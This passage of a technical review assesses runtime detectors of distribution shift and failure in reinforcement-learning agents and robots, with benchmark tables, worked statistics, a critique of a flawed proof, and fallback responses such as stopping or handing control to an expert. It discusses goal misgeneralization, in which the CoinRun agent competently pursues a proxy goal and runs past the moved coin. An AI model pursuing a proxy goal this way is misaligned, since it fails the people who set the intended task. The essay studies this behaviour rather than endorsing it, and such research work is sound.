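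They suggest monitoring readings separately or in groups. This would make a damaged joint easier to detect, but each additional monitor can also raise false alarms. With 20 independent monitors that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a normal run, 64% of normal runs would have at least one false alarm.

The paper gives no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate. Its evidence consists of traces of single runs, in which a reader who already knows when the change happened can find the rise in prediction error. These traces support the claim that prediction error often responds to a change, but they do not show how an automatic alarm would perform.

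### Eight detectors on one lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues published OOD-RL-Bench, the benchmark that includes the lunar-landing runs, in July 2026. It compares detectors on the same trained agent, using 30 normal runs to fit them and 20 runs for each kind of change. The spacecraft's eight readings cover its position, velocity, tilt, rotation and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. It can fire its main engine or either side engine, or do nothing.

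Five of the nine changes are edits to recorded runs. Each either adds noise, sets readings to zero, shuffles some readings in time, shifts the whole range of readings, or replaces each observation with an older one. The other four take effect during flight: an engine command sticks, every movement becomes larger, movements become larger only when the main engine fires, or movements become gradually larger over 200 steps.

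Scores tend to rise late in a normal landing, so the benchmark compares each score after a change with the score at the same step of an undisturbed run. This correction had the largest effect on a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart (second to last in the next table), lowering its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC | Average delay (steps) |
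|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Smallest sampled prediction error | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density | Rarity of the readings | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Variance between predictions | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average readings | 0.649 | 109 |
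| Lyapunov divergence | Separation of similar trajectories | 0.539 | 262 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation of one statistic | 0.495 | 146 |

PEDM and ensemble disagreement both use several dynamics models, but only PEDM compares their predictions with what happened. If an engine suddenly became stronger, the models' predictions would still agree until the spacecraft reached a state that was rare in their training data. This may explain much of the gap between the two methods.

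The results differ greatly between kinds of change, which the averages don't show. The last column of the next table gives the proportion of normal steps that the best detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the changed steps.

| Change | Best detector | AUROC | Normal steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Readings set to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0% |
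| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0% |
| Shifted range of readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 1% |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% |
| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 51% |
| All movements enlarged | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% |
| Movements enlarged gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% |
| Movements enlarged with main engine only | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% |

The AUROC of 0.927 for enlarged movements comes from a drastic change. It matches PEDM's result in a separate test at a severity of 0.8, where the spacecraft moves 2.2 times as far as normal at every step. In that test, AUROC was 0.826 when movements were 1.6 times normal and 0.608 when they were 1.15 times normal. A worn motor or a slightly heavier load would be more like the smallest change.

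Dynamics models should in principle be good at detecting delayed observations, because the recorded action no longer matches the recorded movement. But if the delay shifts both states in each step by the same amount, every pair of states is still a real transition from a normal flight. The recorded action is wrong only when the agent took a different action a few steps earlier. PEDM then has to detect the effect of one engine firing during one step, which may be smaller than the usual variation in its predictions.

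The test also leaves out how a delay would affect the flight itself. The experimenters delayed the observations after the flight had finished, so the policy never acted on old information. With a delay during the flight, the policy might steer too late and reach states that a detector could recognise more easily.

The change that depends on the main engine has a labelling problem. The benchmark counts every step after the change as abnormal, including steps on which the main engine is off and the physics is normal. Suppose a detector is perfect when the engine fires and no better than chance otherwise. If the engine fires on a fraction f of steps, the AUROC is

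f × 1 + (1 − f) × 0.5 = 0.5 + f/2

At f = 0.27, this gives about 0.636, which is PEDM's score. The benchmark paper does not report how often the engine fired, so PEDM may not have been perfect on those steps, but a low AUROC here is still weak evidence of a poor detector.

PEDM's average delay for this change was 334 steps, the maximum possible, so the alarm did not go off in any of the 20 runs before they ended. The labels cannot explain this, though, because a single step above the threshold would have set off the alarm. The threshold was the largest normal error, and a normal touchdown may have pushed it very high, because the readings for leg contact jump from 0 to 1.

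The details of the test also decided the outcome for the stuck engine command. PEDM received the command the policy issued, not the one the engine carried out. The kernel density detector ignores commands, but it did better because the fault soon took the spacecraft to unusual positions and speeds.

Results from one environment and one trained agent can disprove a general claim, such as that the detector with the best AUROC raises the earliest alarms, but they can't establish a ranking. PEDM came first on this spacecraft, but DEXTER beat it on most minor changes in tests by Nasvytis and colleagues. Mittag and colleagues describe their results as a demonstration of the benchmark, and note that agents that receive more readings, partial observations or images would need separate tests.

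### Signals that need no dynamics model

The benchmark compares prediction error with simpler measures of unfamiliar readings. When all movements became larger, the time-series detector had an AUROC of 0.899, close to PEDM's 0.927, and raised an alarm after 27 steps on average, compared with 297 for PEDM. PEDM took longer partly because its threshold was stricter. When the whole range of readings shifted, Mahalanobis distance was enough to detect the change at once.

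Measures of this kind can detect the consequences of a fault without modelling its cause. If ice makes the robot slide, its tilt and speed will become unusual, and a distance in state space will increase. These measures are less useful while individual readings still look normal. The time-series detector scored 0.533 for delayed observations and 0.489 for movements that changed only with the main engine, both close to chance. PEDM did only moderately better in those cases, but its scores carried some information about the change.

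An agent's own networks can also help detect shifts. Many agents estimate the return from each available action, and an ensemble of such agents may disagree about these estimates in unfamiliar situations. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) tested this on a cart that balances a pole and on a swinging pendulum. It also tested two methods that need less computation, both of which run one network several times with random parts switched off. Dropout switches off the outputs of units, and DropConnect switches off individual weights.

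On the cart, the ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.993 when the pole was four times its normal length, and DropConnect reached 0.992 when gravity was eight times normal. Shifts were harder to detect on the pendulum, where Dropout did best, with 0.727 at five times normal gravity. The ensemble's best result there was 0.619.

These figures are each method's best results across many altered versions of the task, so they are a poor guide to typical performance. The changes were also far larger than those in Danesh and Fern's tests. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro evaluated the detectors only on versions in which the trained agent failed, which may be easier to detect than versions with mild changes.

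Policy entropy would take the least computation of any signal, because the policy already calculates the probability of each action. Zollicoffer and colleagues plotted it against the KL score at several stages of training and found a weak relationship at each one, both for steps that the KL bound flagged and for steps it did not. They conclude that the policy alone may not be enough to detect that the world has changed.

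This fits the fact that a policy can be certain of its action even when the outcome is unpredictable. But Zollicoffer and colleagues compared entropy with another detector's score, not with the known times of the changes. Their plots therefore suggest that entropy cannot replace the KL score, but they don't show how many changes entropy would have detected by itself.

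## Whether a surprising situation is one in which the policy fails

In these benchmarks, a detector scores well if it notices that an engine has become stronger, whether or not the spacecraft then crashes. The third premise of the argument goes further and claims that high prediction error marks situations in which the policy will do badly. To test that claim, an experimenter has to record the error and the outcome of each run together. There are four combinations:

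| | Policy fails | Policy copes |
|---|---|---|
| High prediction error | A simulated walker falls to its knees when gravity rises by 50% | A real quadcopter climbs more slowly than its model predicts but still flies its route |
| Normal prediction error | A robot walks, just as predicted, to the place where the flag used to be | A robot crosses the laboratory floor |

The premise holds only if most runs fall in the top-left and bottom-right cells, where surprise and failure are either both present or both absent. Runs in the top-right cell are false alarms, and those in the bottom-left cell are failures without an alarm.

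A monitor can detect a change perfectly and still predict failure no better than chance. Suppose the robot crosses a laboratory floor 100 times and a carpet 100 times, and falls 10 times on each. A monitor that raises an alarm on every carpet crossing and no others has an AUROC of 1 for detecting carpet. But it flags half of the falls (10 of 20) and half of the safe crossings (90 of 180), so its AUROC for predicting falls is 0.5.

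### What the model and the policy each learn

Domberg and Schildbach expect the model's errors and the policy's failures to coincide because both networks learned from the same data. But the networks learn different things from it, since the model has to predict every sensor reading, while the policy only has to pick a good action.

A policy can cope even where the model predicts badly. If carpet shortens each of a robot's steps by 2 cm, a model with frozen weights will keep overestimating the steps by that amount. But the policy gets new readings 40 times a second and chooses each action based on where the leg actually is, so the shortfall may hardly matter.

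A policy can also fail in a situation that isn't surprising. A robot may have fallen so often in training that its model predicts falls well, but its policy may never have learned to recover from a fall because nothing it tried after falling earned much reward.

Shared data can also be consistent with more than one goal. If the flag stood at the east end of the maze throughout training, "go to the flag" and "go east" earned the same reward. A model of the maze's physics can be accurate under either goal, so its accuracy does not show which one the policy learned.

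### Changed dynamics and the best action

A proof that changed dynamics always harm the old policy would support the premise more firmly than shared data does. Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) offer one in *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, arguing that a policy trained under one range of dynamics is suboptimal under any dynamics outside that range.

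Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q_φ gives these values under the training dynamics, with parameters φ such as mass and friction, and Q_t gives them under the new dynamics, with parameters φ_t. According to the proof, Q_φ and Q_t must differ by at least an amount proportional to the change in the parameters, so the old policy must rank some actions wrongly.

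The argument for a minimum difference uses the Bellman operator T_φ, which recalculates each action value as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows under dynamics φ. The true values are the ones that this recalculation leaves unchanged, so T_φQ_φ = Q_φ. Writing ‖·‖ for the largest difference over all states and actions, the triangle inequality gives

(1 + γ)‖Q_φ − Q_t‖ ≥ ‖T_φQ_t − T_tQ_t‖

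This much is correct. To complete the argument, the right-hand side has to be at least some positive amount. But the lemma that Danesh and colleagues cite limits it from above:

‖T_φQ_t − T_tQ_t‖ ≤ γ(L_R + L_T‖Q_t‖_Lip)‖φ − φ_t‖

Here L_R, L_T and ‖Q_t‖_Lip limit how sharply the reward, the transitions and the action values can vary. The proof then uses the lemma's upper bound as if it were a lower bound, but x ≥ y and y ≤ 5 do not imply x ≥ 5.

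A simple case contradicts the conclusion as well as the proof. Suppose a robot's only reward is a penalty for motor effort, so its best policy is to leave its motors off. If the floor becomes slippery, the same push sends the robot further, but the penalty for the push is unchanged and the robot makes no effort afterwards. All the action values therefore stay the same, although the claimed minimum difference is greater than zero.

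The move from different values to wrongly ranked actions does not follow either. Suppose the robot can take a long or a short stride, with these action values:

| Floor | Long stride | Short stride | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 7 | Long |
| Carpet | 9 | 6 | Long |
| Ice | 2 | 5 | Short |

Carpet lowers both values, but the long stride is still better, so the old policy is still right. Only the ice changes the ranking. The claimed difference is positive whenever the parameters differ, so by the same reasoning no policy could be optimal on two floors within its training range.

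The lemma does support a limit in the other direction, which Danesh and colleagues also derive:

‖Q_φ − Q_t‖ ≤ [γ/(1 − γ)] (L_R + L_T‖Q_t‖_Lip)‖φ − φ_t‖

If ε is the right-hand side, no action's value can change by more than ε. An optimal policy therefore remains optimal if, in every state, the value of its action exceeds that of every alternative by more than 2ε. On the carpet, the values changed by 1 and the long stride had led by 3, so it remained the best action.

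This result applies best to an agent with a short list of actions. A robot that sets joint angles can vary its actions by small amounts, so almost any change in dynamics will make its policy slightly suboptimal. However, the premise is about failure, and a robot can take a stride 1 cm longer than ideal without falling.

The limit can be too large to be reassuring even for small changes, though. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. The other constants are large near a fall, where a slight difference in tilt can decide whether the robot collects hundreds more rewards or none. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that real contact between objects can violate their smoothness assumptions altogether.

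Danesh and colleagues train several critics, which are networks that estimate action values, and use the disagreement among their estimates as a warning signal instead of prediction error. For a simulated four-legged robot with altered mass, disagreement fell over three phases of training while the return in the target environment rose. They describe this as a strong negative correlation. But each phase trained the agent on a wider range of masses, which should both reduce disagreement and improve the policy, so the correlation does not show that disagreement predicts which runs of one fixed policy will fail.

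They also used the signal to decide whether a controller was ready for a real quadruped. Disagreement was above the threshold after training with up to 1 kg of added or removed mass, and below it after training with up to 3 kg. The robot then carried a 3 kg load over concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo in 60-second trials without failing. These trials support approving the later controller, but they are not evidence that the rejected one would have failed.

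### Successful and failed plans on Push-T

A more direct test compares the prediction errors of successful and failed runs. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for two world models, LeWorldModel and PLDM, which predict codes for images instead of the images themselves. The task was Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface towards a target arrangement.

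These agents plan with the world model instead of using a separate policy network. A planner generates 300 sequences of actions, and the model predicts where each would lead. The planner keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal and generates new sequences similar to them. After 30 rounds, the agent carries out the resulting sequence, which covers 25 steps, before planning again.

Maes and colleagues recorded 256 runs in each of four settings. The starting positions and goals came from:

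- expert demonstrations that the model had trained on;
- expert demonstrations held back from training;
- recordings of an agent acting at random;
- recordings of an agent acting at random, with altered colours, shapes, sizes and backgrounds.

Prediction error rose as the settings became less familiar, which supports the second premise. Within each setting, however, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped for both models, so prediction error did not reliably indicate whether a plan would succeed.

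The evidence for this consists of plotted distributions, which are compatible with a weak relationship. Two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart share 62% of their area, yet a score with those distributions has an AUROC of 0.76. The plots do show that no threshold cleanly separates success from failure.

Prediction error could still predict failure across a mixture of settings. LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of plans on familiar expert data and 50.8% on the unfamiliar random-action recordings. If an agent faced each setting equally often, an alarm that perfectly identified the unfamiliar one but carried no other information would flag 89% of failures and 35% of successes, for an AUROC of 0.77. Yet about half of its alarms would come before plans that succeed, and within either setting it could not distinguish failures from successes. An experimenter who pooled all the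 runs could easily mistake the AUROC for evidence that surprise identifies the plans that will fail.

Maes and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failed plans. Their comparison does not establish this, because they did not vary the error while keeping the inputs equally familiar. They may also have measured the wrong errors. The planner compares hundreds of action sequences, but only the one the agent carries out produces an error to record. If the model wrongly predicts that the best sequence will miss the target, the planner rejects it and the mistake never appears in the data. An average over a whole run can also hide one large error at the moment the agent touches the block.

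It is unclear how far the result applies to a robot whose policy doesn't use the model. A wrong prediction can directly cause a planner to choose bad actions, so prediction error might predict failure better on Push-T than it would for such a robot. But a planner also searches for action sequences with good predicted outcomes, including some whose predicted outcomes are good only because the model is wrong. Maes and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the 12% success rate of another method, TD-MPC2, when it learned Push-T from recorded data. Its actions drifted away from the recorded ones, and its predictions for those unfamiliar actions were unreliable.

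They also changed one visual feature at a time in the random-action setting and measured how often plans succeeded:

| Change | LeWorldModel | PLDM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% |

Changing the agent's shape halved LeWorldModel's success rate but made no real difference to PLDM's. An alarm triggered by the new shape would therefore be a useful warning for LeWorldModel and a false alarm for PLDM. Measuring only how unusual the world has become is not enough to determine whether a change is dangerous, because the danger also depends on the agent.

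### The coin that moved

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. A standard example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When experimenters move it elsewhere, the agent jumps over it and keeps running to the right.

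In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right and another with the coin in random places. The first agent then played levels where the coin had been moved, using 1,000 random seeds in each experiment. Whenever the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, the second agent acted as the expert and chose the action for that step. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and every other outcome earned nothing.

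Their five measures of uncertainty all came from the probabilities that the policy gave to its possible actions. Two were the probability and the logit (the raw score from which the network calculates the probability) of the most likely action, two were the same values for the action that the agent had picked, and the fifth was the entropy of the policy. All five led to more coins than playing without help, with no significant difference between them.

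The agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin and mostly asked after passing it, at the far right wall. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent detects that the wall has no coin and the level has not ended. A simpler explanation is that the policy was not trained on standing by the wall, because during training the agent touched the coin there and the level ended.

Their thresholds also indicate that the policy's uncertainty responded little to the moved coin. They set each threshold at a percentile of the values recorded in training, so one that flagged 20% of training steps would also flag about 20% of test steps if nothing had changed. In the test environment, the agent asked for help at very nearly the rates set in training. Its uncertainty therefore had almost the same overall distribution in both environments, so it would have an AUROC close to 0.5 as a step-by-step detector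 of the change.

Trinh and colleagues then tried to detect unusual observations directly with Deep SVDD. This method trains a network to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible, and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. One version took the game's images as input and barely outperformed the measures of action uncertainty. Trinh and colleagues think this may be because the coin covers so few pixels. The other version used latent features, the numbers in the last layer of the policy network before its output, and did clearly better.

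They also tested an agent that asked for help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. At the same overall rate of requests, it did significantly better than all five measures of action uncertainty and about as well as Deep SVDD.

Random requests help because they are spread over the whole level. Suppose the expert's advice could change the outcome during any of the 10 steps before the agent passes the coin. An agent that asks at random on 10% of steps has a 65% chance of asking at least once in that time, while an agent that asks only at the wall will always ask too late. The latent-feature version of Deep SVDD also asked throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no link between its requests and the appearance of the coin, so that version may have done well for the same reason as the random agent.

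The experiment shows only that help from an expert is valuable. Without the random agent, it would have seemed to show that uncertainty is a good guide to when help is needed. Any test of an alarm that calls for help needs a comparison with a random agent.

### What the agent's features leave out

To find out how much better the timing of requests for help could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. They trained these networks on levels with moved coins, which a real warning system could not train on, so the results indicate what is possible with advance knowledge of the change. Both networks did far better than random requests, and even better than the expert playing alone.

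| Input to the network | Asked for help with the coin present | Asked for help with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of the time | 0% of the time |
| The agent's latent features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% of the time |

The network that saw the images had learned to request help when a coin appeared. The network that received the agent's features requested help more often when there was no coin, and its requests came mostly near ledges. Many coins in its practice levels were on ledges, so it could do well without information about the coin.

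Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin. This would make sense, because running to the right was enough to earn the reward in training. But their evidence is indirect, since a network may ignore information it does not need. Training a classifier to find the coin's position from the features alone would be a stronger test.

Trinh and colleagues did not test forward prediction error. If a model were trained on the agent's own experience, its error would probably rise when the moved coin first enters the picture, because its training gives no basis for predicting a coin there. But if the image is 64 pixels square and the coin covers 16 pixels, the coin makes up only 0.4% of the image. New terrain also enters the picture as the agent runs, and the model cannot predict that either, because every level is different, so the coin would add a small error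 to a large and variable one.

A model that has learned how objects move across the screen should predict the coin's position fairly well once the coin is in view. Jumping over the coin uses the same physics as any other jump. The largest error would probably come at the wall, where a model that also predicts reward would wrongly predict 10 points and the end of the level. An alarm based on that error would go off after the mistake, in the same place as most of the agent's requests for help.

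Better features might make the first of these errors easier to detect, but only if they represent the coin. An encoder like ICM's would probably not represent a coin that stays still whatever the agent does. The agent's competence also makes an alarm less likely, because an agent that runs and jumps as skilfully as before produces transitions much like those in its training data.

### A benchmark for asking for help

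*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark paper by an overlapping group, treats deciding when to ask for help as a separate problem, named Learning to Yield and Request Control. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether a novice agent or an expert should act. The novice has mastered its training tasks but faces different ones in the test, and the coordination policy must learn without access to the expert or the test tasks.

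The benchmark also deducts points for help, which the CoinRun experiment did not. Each step under the expert's control loses the agent α times the expert's average reward per step. If the expert usually earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, the deduction is 0.05 points per step, or 1 point for 20 steps of help. At α = 1, an agent that always defers to the expert scores about zero. The final score combines results over several values of α because the cost of an expert's time varies between uses.

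Engineers also need to choose an alarm threshold before they have seen the new environment. The benchmark sets it by simulating the test on the training tasks, with the trained novice as the expert and a weaker agent, trained on only a few of those tasks, as the novice. The simulation is realistic only if the weaker agent performs about as badly as the real novice will in the new environment, so engineers need a rough estimate of the real novice's performance there.

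Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, training more than 2,600 coordination policies. The methods included detectors of unfamiliar inputs and random requests with a tuned probability. No method was consistently best, and all performed substantially worse than a coordination policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues attribute this gap to the simple kinds of candidate policy, since their rehearsals were good at picking the best candidate.

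### Predicting failure from two signals

More encouraging evidence comes from robots that learned to handle objects by imitating human demonstrations. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) proposes FIPER, which raises an alarm only when both the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its planned actions are uncertain.

The first signal is RND's novelty score. FIPER applies RND to the policy's encoding of its camera images and joint readings, and sums the error over a short window of recent decisions.

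This version of RND trains its predictor only on successful runs, so an observation can count as unfamiliar even if the robot met many like it in failed attempts. A common kind of failure should therefore still register as unfamiliar, whereas it would count as normal under a dynamics model trained on all of the robot's experience.

The second signal measures uncertainty about actions. The policies in these experiments can generate many different action sequences from one observation, so FIPER samples a batch and calculates its entropy. Römer and colleagues chose entropy over variance because a good policy may have several acceptable options. Suppose half the sampled actions pass an obstacle 10 cm to its left and half pass 10 cm to its right. The variance is 100 cm², but the entropy is only 1 bit because there are two options. If the actions are instead spread evenly over eight positions across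 the same 20 cm, including some that hit the obstacle, the variance falls to roughly 40 cm² and the entropy rises to 3 bits. The policy is more uncertain in the second case, so entropy is the better measure here.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, calibrating it on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They created unfamiliar conditions by changing, for example, the size of the blocks or the starting position of a chair. Each cell in the next table gives the balanced accuracy, then the time of the alarm as a fraction of the longest allowed run. Balanced accuracy is the average of the proportion of failures flagged and the proportion of successes not flagged, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

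| Task | RND alone | Action entropy alone | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks (simulated) | 0.59; 0.17 | 0.65; 0.30 | 0.66; 0.32 |
| Stack blocks (simulated) | 0.70; 0.16 | 0.73; 0.27 | 0.73; 0.28 |
| Push-T (simulated) | 0.55; 0.02 | 0.71; 0.31 | 0.71; 0.32 |
| Fold a rope (real) | 0.72; 0.44 | 0.82; 0.13 | 0.85; 0.33 |
| Push a chair (real) | 0.80; 0.11 | 0.80; 0.23 | 0.96; 0.27 |
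| Average | 0.67; 0.18 | 0.74; 0.25 | 0.78; 0.30 |

Most of the accuracy came from action entropy. Adding RND raised the average by 0.04, and four-fifths of that gain came from the chair task. RND's very early alarms on Push-T are no advantage, because with an accuracy of 0.55 they hardly distinguished failures from successes. The best of four earlier methods had an average accuracy of 0.69, with alarms at 0.35 of the maximum run length.

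The alarm times do not show how much warning the robot had. An alarm at 0.30 is early if the robot drops a block at 0.60 but late if it drops one at 0.20. Measuring lead time would require a record of when each failure began or became unavoidable.

FIPER's strictness also depends on the type of threshold. With the settings used for the table, it flagged 91% of failures but also 35% of successes. If 10% of runs fail, only 22% of its alarms would be correct. A conformal threshold, which limits false alarms in familiar conditions, flagged 72% of failures and 16% of successes, but the average alarm came later, at 0.47 instead of 0.30. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these five tasks, so all the methods might do somewhat worse on a new task.

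Requiring both signals greatly reduced false alarms. When either signal alone could trigger the alarm, FIPER with its usual threshold type caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes.

Römer and colleagues also compared the two signals' average scores for successes and failures in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Both signals were clearly higher for failures in familiar conditions than for successes in unfamiliar ones. A detector of distribution shift would be expected to show the reverse, so this is the best evidence here that a novelty score can carry information about failure itself. However, the averages do not guarantee good predictions. One earlier method had a larger difference between the average scores of successes and failures, yet it raised false alarms on all but 24% of successful runs.

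Agia and colleagues' method adds up its score from the start of the run, and failed runs usually last longer because the robot never completes the task. Römer and colleagues found that such totals identify failed runs mainly by how long they last. This can make an alarm look better than it is, because its accuracy increases even though it comes late.

FIPER's results do not carry over easily to CoinRun, where a detector of unusual latent features did no better than random requests. FIPER's RND signal also relies on the policy's own encoding, so if that encoding leaves out the coin, RND cannot detect the coin's new position. The CoinRun agent's action uncertainty was no higher overall with a moved coin than in training, so FIPER's action-uncertainty signal would probably stay low too. FIPER raises an alarm only when both signals are high, so it would be unlikely to raise one before the agent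 had run past the coin.

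## Cautious responses that leave the policy unchanged

The fourth premise is that when the alarm goes off on the ice, the robot still has time to act, and some available response works better than taking the next stride. A good detector is not enough to make this true, because even an alarm that predicts every fall is useless if the robot can do nothing to avoid them.

### When a response is worth its cost

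Let p be the probability that the policy will fail if it carries on after an alarm. Suppose success is worth S, failure is worth F and the cautious response is worth R. Carrying on is then worth (1 − p)S + pF on average, so responding is better when

p > (S − R)/(S − F)

For example, a delivery robot might earn 10 for a delivery, lose 100 for a fall and lose 2 for stopping to wait for a person. It should stop if the probability of a fall, p, is above 12/110, or 11%. If 10% of runs failed, 22% of the alarms from FIPER, the failure predictor of Römer and colleagues, would be correct, which is enough to justify stopping. If the robot lost 25 for each wait instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 32% and it should ignore the same alarms. For a quadcopter in flight, cutting the motors is about as bad as failing, so almost no alarm would justify it.

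The formula assumes that the response works equally well whether or not the policy was about to fail, which may not be true in practice. Crouching, for example, is harder on a sloping sheet of ice, where the policy is more likely to fail, than on a laboratory floor, where crouching is unnecessary.

To measure the benefit of an alarm, an experimenter needs to run the same policy under several conditions. Suppose these were the results for a robot that responds to its alarm by crouching:

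| What the robot does | Falls in 100 crossings of ice |
|---|---|
| Never crouches | 40 |
| Crouches at random times, as often and for as long as with the alarm | 30 |
| Crouches when the alarm goes off | 18 |
| Crouches only when it would otherwise fall | 5 |

The alarm and the crouch together prevent 22 falls. Crouching often accounts for ten of those, and the information in the alarm accounts for the other 12. A perfect trigger would prevent 13 more, but crouching could not prevent the last five, whatever triggered it. In a simulator, the experimenter can build the perfect trigger by copying the state, running the policy in the copy, and making the robot crouch only if the simulated robot falls there. Repeating all four conditions on ordinary floors would show how much time the robot loses to false alarms.

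The random condition is the easiest to leave out, but in CoinRun random requests for help did about as well as the best detector.

### Stopping, slowing and switching controllers

Domberg and Schildbach suggested an emergency stop, which suits some machines better than others. A robot arm that pushes blocks can usually freeze where it is. A walking robot may topple if it freezes mid-stride, and a quadcopter has to keep its propellers turning to stay in the air. These machines need a separate controller to stop safely, and that controller has to work in the changed conditions, so hovering, for example, is a poor response to a damaged propeller.

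Slowing down reduces the distance a robot covers before it can stop. A wheeled robot that travels at speed v, notices a problem after t seconds and brakes at a rate a needs a distance of

vt + v²/2a

A robot moving at 2 m/s, with a detection delay of half a second and braking at 2 m/s², stops in 2 metres. At 1 m/s it stops in 0.75 metres. If ice cuts the braking rate to 0.5 m/s², the slower robot needs 1.5 metres. Slowing down makes up for some of the detection delay, but only if the robot slows before it needs to stop.

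*GONet* (2018), an early demonstration of automatic stopping, used a network that estimates from camera images whether a robot can safely drive over the ground ahead. The estimate triggered an emergency stop that kept a robot from colliding with things or falling down stairs. Because the network detects hazards rather than surprise, it can stop the robot even at a staircase that looks familiar.

In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) used a neural network to steer a robot in familiar types of environment, and a novelty detector switched it to a conservative baseline in novel ones. The network drove 50% faster than the baseline. A false alarm only slows the robot. If the detector wrongly switched to the baseline for 20% of the distance in familiar places, the robot would still be about 36% faster than the baseline overall.

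The 50% figure measures the benefit of having the network. The detector's benefit is the number of collisions it prevents by keeping the network from driving in novel places.

Switching controllers can also cause problems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) argues that the switch is often abrupt and makes a vehicle's driving uncomfortable and unpredictable. Pedestrians who expect the vehicle to keep moving may react badly if it suddenly brakes. The paper instead makes the vehicle prefer actions that are certainly safe over those whose predicted safety is uncertain. In simulations with novel obstacles, this method caused fewer collisions than a baseline that ignored uncertainty. The vehicle avoided uncertain regions early, which reduced the need for a safety controller to intervene.

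### Backing away from the unfamiliar part of the scene

A robot that stops at a closed door may stay there until someone helps it. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) tried to get a robot out of such situations without human help. They worked with navigation policies trained to imitate people steering a robot by remote control.

InFeR's alarm measures how novel a camera image is in the policy's own encoding, so it is related to prediction error but needs no dynamics model. Training penalises the policy according to the KL divergence of its codes from a standard normal distribution. Familiar images therefore get codes near the centre, while an unfamiliar image is likely to get one further out. For a code coordinate with a standard deviation of 1, a mean of 0.5 adds 0.125 nats to the alarm's score and a mean of 3 adds 4.5. Conformal calibration sets the alarm's threshold.

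The system then identifies which part of the image contributed most to the score. It calculates how strongly each region of the network's internal feature maps affects the score and divides the resulting heatmap into left, centre and right. If the unfamiliar part is on the right, the robot turns left, and vice versa. Otherwise it retraces its path by replaying its recent actions backwards. If several attempts fail to lower the score, it asks for help.

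Wang and colleagues tested this on a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, with 20 trials for each kind of failure. As a control, they kept the same alarm but chose the corrective actions at random. These are the numbers of trials in which the robot detected the problem and handled it correctly:

| Problem | Actions guided by the heatmap | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images go black | 20 | 20 |
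| Dead end | 19 | 15 |
| Blocked path with a way round nearby | 15 | 11 |
| Moving obstacle at close range | 17 | 11 |

With the black images excluded, the guided version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and the random version in 37, so it helps to know where the unfamiliar thing is. The robot also resolved dead ends faster with the heatmap, taking 11 seconds on average instead of 20.

The control randomises what the robot does after an alarm, but not when the alarm goes off, so it cannot show how much the alarm's timing contributed. The trials also had no condition in which the original policy carried on. The correct response to a black image or a dead end was to ask for help, so a robot that asked for help at every alarm would have scored perfectly on those two rows.

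InFeR keeps the policy's weights fixed once the robot is in use, but requires first training a modified version of the policy. The modified version succeeded as often as the original on one ordinary navigation task (90%) and less often on another (80% versus 90%). In a longer demonstration, the robot finished a 300-metre route through a cluttered plaza and a park, recovering from three failures without human help.

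### Handing control to an expert

The error from random network distillation (RND) can also determine when an expert should take over. *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called RND-DAgger, which trains RND's predictor on the situations in the expert's demonstrations and then lets the learned policy act. When the RND error exceeds a threshold, the expert takes control. In the paper's experiments, the best threshold was twice the average error on the training data.

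The expert gives control back only after the error has stayed below the threshold for W steps in a row. Without this minimum, control would pass back and forth many times a second whenever the error hovered around the threshold. If the walking robot used W = 20, the expert would keep control until the robot had spent half a second in familiar states.

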